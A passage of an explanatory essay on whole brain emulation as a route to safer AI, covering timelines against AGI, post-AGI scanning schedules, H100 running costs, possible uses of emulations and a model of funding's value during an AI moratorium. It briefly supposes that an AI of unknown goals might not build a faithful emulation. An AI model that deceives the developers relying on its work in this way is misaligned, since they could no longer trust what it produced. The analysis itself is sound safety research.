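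AGI forecasts vary just as much, but their range starts earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews these forecasts for the research organization RAND and defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

| Event | Forecast |
|---|---|
| AGI, according to some leaders of AI companies | 2027–2030 |
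| AGI, according to prediction markets and models based on computing power | 2030s |
| Machines that outperform people at every task, median of a survey of experts | 2047 |
| Human emulation, Schons's optimistic estimate | Late 2040s |
| Human emulation, Sandberg's median | 2064 |
| Human emulation, Schons's estimate with 20 to 50 years added | Late 2060s to late 2090s |

The dates overlap only if AGI comes late and emulation keeps to an optimistic schedule. The survey is also weaker evidence for late AGI than it looks. It dates from 2023, its median was 13 years earlier than that of a survey from the year before, and it asked when AI would outperform people at every task, which is a demanding standard. De novo AI is also far ahead of emulation, since language models already do a wide range of intellectual work and nobody has emulated a worm.

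AI might speed up emulation before AGI arrives, but Schons doubts that it would help enough. The work consists of dozens of steps that depend on one another, and in many of them chemistry limits how fast tissue can be handled. If AI made half of a 20-year project instantaneous but didn't speed up the other half, the project would still take 10 years.

Schons's date is also for a generic human model rather than a copy of the doctor, because he expects that researchers will have to pool data from many brains to build the first models. A generic model wouldn't inherit any particular person's values, so the main safety argument for emulation wouldn't apply to it. The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition suggests that Schons may also have in mind a model that can't learn. That seems less certain, since he lists changes in wiring as a requirement for any viable emulation.

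### Attempts to change the order

The Foresight Institute has brought researchers together several times to ask whether emulation could catch up with AGI. Sandberg chaired a workshop in Oxford in May 2023, according to *EA relevant Foresight Institute workshops in 2023*. The institute explained that earlier discussions had generally assumed emulation was a long way off, while estimates for AGI were very uncertain. It held the workshop because many people had since come to expect AGI sooner. The programme in the institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) includes Dalrymple's talk "Rethinking Uploading Given 10-Year AI Timelines" and one by Sandberg whose title ends "Too Little, Too Late?"

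*Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) describes a follow-up workshop in Berkeley in May 2024, where about 60 researchers, entrepreneurs and funders compared four routes to safer AI: detailed copies of human brains, "lo-fi" models built from partial data or animals, brain-computer interfaces, and AI with prosocial traits. A group planning an update of the 2008 roadmap said emulations could be "aligned by default" and have superhuman capabilities.

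Maria Avramidou of Oxford made a more careful version of that claim, arguing that a successful emulation should start with human values, but that what became of those values would depend on which emulations survived and multiplied, and therefore on the environment people built for them.

The lo-fi route appeals to people who expect AGI soon because it could be faster and cheaper. Catalin Mitelut of New York University planned to record the brains and behaviour of rodents and use language models to predict both. He wondered whether this could avoid much of the work of learning how brains operate. Mineault estimated that about a million hours of neural recordings exist, which might be nearly enough to train large models of the brain.

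Such models could be very useful to neuroscientists. But developers would select them for how well they predict recordings and behaviour, and that kind of selection is how the inner alignment problem arises in ordinary networks. The shortcut most likely to produce a model in time therefore doesn't avoid the inner alignment problem, which was the main reason for wanting an emulation. Koene, who also spoke in Berkeley, has a goal closer to the original idea. He wants a model of one particular animal that can reproduce one of that animal's memories.

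Research could also be useful before anyone completes an emulation. *Digital people could make AI safer* accepts that digital people have only a small chance of arriving before AGI, but suggests that the same neuroscience might lead to better brain-computer interfaces, which might help with alignment. Rao, however, describes interfaces as an expensive, slow and high-risk route to aligned AGI.

### How long emulation would take after AGI

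If AGI comes first, it could help to build emulations, and the 2026 memo estimates how quickly. Some present obstacles would disappear. Correcting the tracing of a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours at the speed people managed on the human brain sample, but the memo predicts that advanced AI would do it for almost nothing. Other steps would still take months.

| Step | Time after AGI | What AI can't hurry |
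|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons change with experience | 3–12 months | Neurons in a dish need 1–3 months to mature, and researchers need at least two batches |
| Scan mice, emulate them and check their behaviour | 2–4 months | Each correction takes weeks or months |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Tissue has to soak, set, swell and take up stains |

The steps have to happen largely in this order, because there is little point in emulating a mouse without some idea of how its synapses change, and a failed human scan would destroy the brain without producing an emulation. Together, the steps take 7 to 20 months. The memo gives six months as a very optimistic total and more than a year as a more realistic one. Its summary gives several years, but a good deal would have to go wrong for the work to take that long.

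More money would speed up the human scan only up to a point. Technicians or robots would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, and preparing and imaging each block would take four or five days. Finishing within a year would take around 16,000 microscopes of a kind that nobody yet makes in such numbers. Four times as many could finish in three months, but the chemistry would take several weeks however many microscopes there were.

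This timetable assumes that a superintelligent AI couldn't find a fundamentally better way to scan a brain. The memo's reason is that a scanner has to collect petabytes of information from features about 15 nanometres across, spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue, and no known signal can carry that much out of a living brain without damaging it. But the author admits that they didn't search hard for alternatives, and it would be surprising if people had already thought of every method a superintelligence could.

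A faster method might not be much use for safety, though. The AI would have designed the scanner, traced the neurons and derived the plasticity rules. If developers didn't know that AI's goals, they would have little reason to trust that the emulation was a faithful copy of a person. They could check some of the AI's work, for example by comparing emulated mice with real ones, but those checks would take up time that the faster method was supposed to save.

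### What an emulation would cost to run

The memo estimates running costs using the H100, a chip that Nvidia makes for AI. The number of chips depends mainly on memory. The memo assumes 170 trillion synapses, each needing about 20 bytes to record its connections, its strength and traces of its recent activity. That comes to roughly 3.5 petabytes, or 3.5 million gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the emulation needs

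3,500,000 ÷ 80 ≈ 44,000 chips

The memo's central estimate is lower, about 20,000, because it assumes that developers could delete many of the weakest synapses without harm. Renting a chip costs about $2 an hour, so the emulation costs

20,000 × $2 = $40,000 per hour

An emulation running at human speed does one hour of a person's work for $40,000. At five times human speed, it does five hours of work for the same amount, or $8,000 per hour of work. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, one-fortieth as much.

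These chips could run an emulation at roughly five times human speed at most. The program updates every neuron 10,000 times per second of the emulated person's life, and all the chips have to finish one update before any can start the next. At normal speed, each update can take up to 100 microseconds. The calculation takes about 11 microseconds, which fits into the 20 available at five times normal speed but not into the 10 available at ten times. Salamon's thousandfold speed-up would leave a tenth of a microsecond, less than the time needed to send a message between chips and get a reply.

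Several of these assumptions could be wrong, and some matter much more than others. The table assumes five times human speed unless otherwise noted.

| Change to the central estimate | Chips | Cost per hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 20,000 | $8,000 |
| The emulation runs only at human speed | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Developers can't safely delete any synapses | 40,000 | $16,000 |
| Developers can delete most synapses | 10,000 | $4,000 |
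| The brain has 260–520 trillion synapses, as Schons's figures imply | 31,000–61,000 | $12,000–$24,000 |
| Chips cost a fortieth as much to rent | 20,000 | $200 |
| A distilled copy needs a thousandth of the hardware | 20 | $8 |

Only the last two changes make an emulation as cheap as a person. Distillation would do so easily, but it replaces the copy with a network that developers have selected based on its behaviour. Cheaper chips would avoid that drawback. If the price of computing halved every two years, it would fall by a factor of 40 in about 11 years. The costs in the memo are therefore a serious obstacle if AGI arrives soon and emulation follows a year later, but they might hardly matter in the late 2040s.

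Cheaper chips would make AI cheaper too, so they wouldn't help emulations compete with it. The memo estimates that the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. It also cites a forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2027, one per cent of which would support only 50 emulations.

### What emulations would still be useful for

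Since AI would do most intellectual work more cheaply, emulations would need a job that specifically requires a human. The memo considers three such jobs and finds the case for each weak, at least during the transition to superintelligence. It doesn't address what emulations might do in the longer term.

#### Trusted workers

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a proposal to run alignment researchers as uploads. The best candidates would be people with rare skills whose judgment others already trust. At $8,000 an hour, a 2,000-hour work-year costs $16 million. That would be a reasonable price for the right person's help in avoiding a catastrophe, particularly if she could do five years of thinking in one year.

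But the biological doctor costs about $400,000 a year, is available immediately, and wouldn't have to die to be scanned. According to the memo, people like her could do the same work for far less money with the help of AI tools. An emulation would be worth the extra money only if the project needed many copies of one person or needed her to think faster than normal.

Good research wouldn't be enough either, because people would have to act on it. One critic of uploading proposals points out that not building strong AGI is already a completely effective safety strategy, but not everyone will adopt it, and asks why everyone would adopt whatever the uploads recommended. Developers might adopt a safe design that was also cheap and capable, but not one that required them to give up an advantage.

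#### A starting point for superintelligence

Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that an emulated person could make themselves more intelligent and then somehow prevent AGI from killing everyone. This approach is attractive because it would start from a mind with human values.

The memo's main objection seems right: AI built from scratch would already exist and would be easier to improve than an emulation, so the plan would work only if everyone stopped improving that AI while the emulation caught up.

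The memo also predicts that the effects of changing an emulated brain would be harder to interpret than the effects of changing an artificial system whose architecture developers control. This is less convincing, because developers control the architecture of today's networks and still can't determine what goals those networks have. A better reason for doubt is that small chemical changes already alter people's personalities, and making someone far more intelligent would be a much larger change.

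Some people who favour a moratorium prefer uploads to AI made by machine learning but still don't consider them safe enough. One argues that even the nicest person, given superintelligence and millions of subjective years, might destroy everyone else by accident, perhaps in a physics experiment. Another considers uploads a worthwhile second option because they would probably think and act much more like biological people than trained AI would.

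#### A specimen of human values

Developers could also study an emulation as a working example of human values. This might need only a handful of copies, so the cost matters less. A thousand hours of the doctor's deliberation would cost $8 million. Researchers could ask her the same question repeatedly from one saved state, changing a single fact each time, which is impossible with a biological person. A scan might also supply the mathematical description of a brain that Christiano's definition of a utility function requires.

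The memo replies that language models trained on human writing already contain a detailed model of human values, and that researchers can interview people without killing them. If values vary a lot, one specimen wouldn't represent everyone, so more people would have to die. The specimen would probably also arrive too late to inform developers' decisions.

Those are good reasons not to wait for an emulation. Only long reflection is hard to get from interviews and language models, since nobody has ever observed a person thinking about a moral question for 300 years. But an emulation would also be least reliable at long reflection, because small errors in its plasticity rules would have the most time to add up.

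### Emulation during a moratorium

All three uses look better if governments stop the development of more advanced AI worldwide, because emulations would have time to arrive and wouldn't have to compete with ever better AI. The memo treats this as the most favourable case and examines how much funding emulation research now would help.

Suppose a moratorium begins just after AGI arrives, and has the same chance h of collapsing in each month that it lasts. Early funding makes emulation available after T months, and without the funding it would take T + Δ months. The funding matters only if the moratorium collapses between those two dates. The probability that it survives for T months is e^(−hT), so the probability that it collapses in that gap is

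e^(−hT) − e^(−h(T + Δ)) = e^(−hT) × (1 − e^(−hΔ))

Since 1 − e^(−hΔ) is never more than hΔ, the benefit is at most

hΔ × e^(−hT)

This is small when h is small, because the moratorium will probably outlast both dates, and small when h is large, because it will probably collapse before either. Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives h = 1/T, which means that the moratorium lasts T months on average. Substituting that value gives the upper limit

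Δ / (eT)

where e is about 2.718. The memo takes T to be 12 months and estimates that spending $100 million before AGI would save about 0.3 months, or nine days. The limit is then 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), which is about 0.9%.

| Average length of moratorium | Chance that it lasts 12 months | Benefit of arriving 0.3 months sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.0006% | 0.0002% |
| 6 months | 14% | 0.7% |
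| 12 months | 37% | 0.9% |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.4% |
| 20 years | 95% | 0.1% |

The top row shows why short pauses wouldn't leave enough time for emulation. A company that stops training its models for a few weeks may gain time to fix a particular fault, but emulation would need about a year, and other companies would keep training theirs. The moratorium has to cover every serious developer and last many times longer than a few weeks.

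The memo then puts a value on the $100 million. It gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle, and a 10% chance that the world would manage a moratorium if they were. It assumes that getting emulations before the moratorium collapsed would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and that nine days would improve the odds of this by 0.3%. The total benefit is

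0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.003 = 0.000003

or three chances in a million. The memo concludes that the money would probably do more good elsewhere.

These inputs are guesses, and few people seem to have examined them. One commenter on the memo called it correct and important, but said almost nobody was reading it. The memo's author used a language model to write most of the appendices containing the detailed cost estimates, and describes those appendices as less polished than the main text. Schons took up emulation mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI, but says the speed of AI development has made him less certain that it would. He now puts more weight on its value to science and medicine.

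The nine-day estimate is the input most worth questioning. It is small because the memo assumes that AGI already exists when the moratorium begins and could quickly redo most of what human researchers had already done. If governments instead stopped AI development before anyone had built AGI, people would have to do far more of the work themselves, and early progress would be much harder to replace.

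Suppose emulation would take 22 years under those conditions, and a large programme started today could cut that to 20. The upper limit would then be 2 ÷ (2.718 × 20), or about 3.7%, four times the memo's figure. Reaching it would require a moratorium that lasted 20 years on average, and even that moratorium would have a 63% chance of collapsing before the first emulation was ready.
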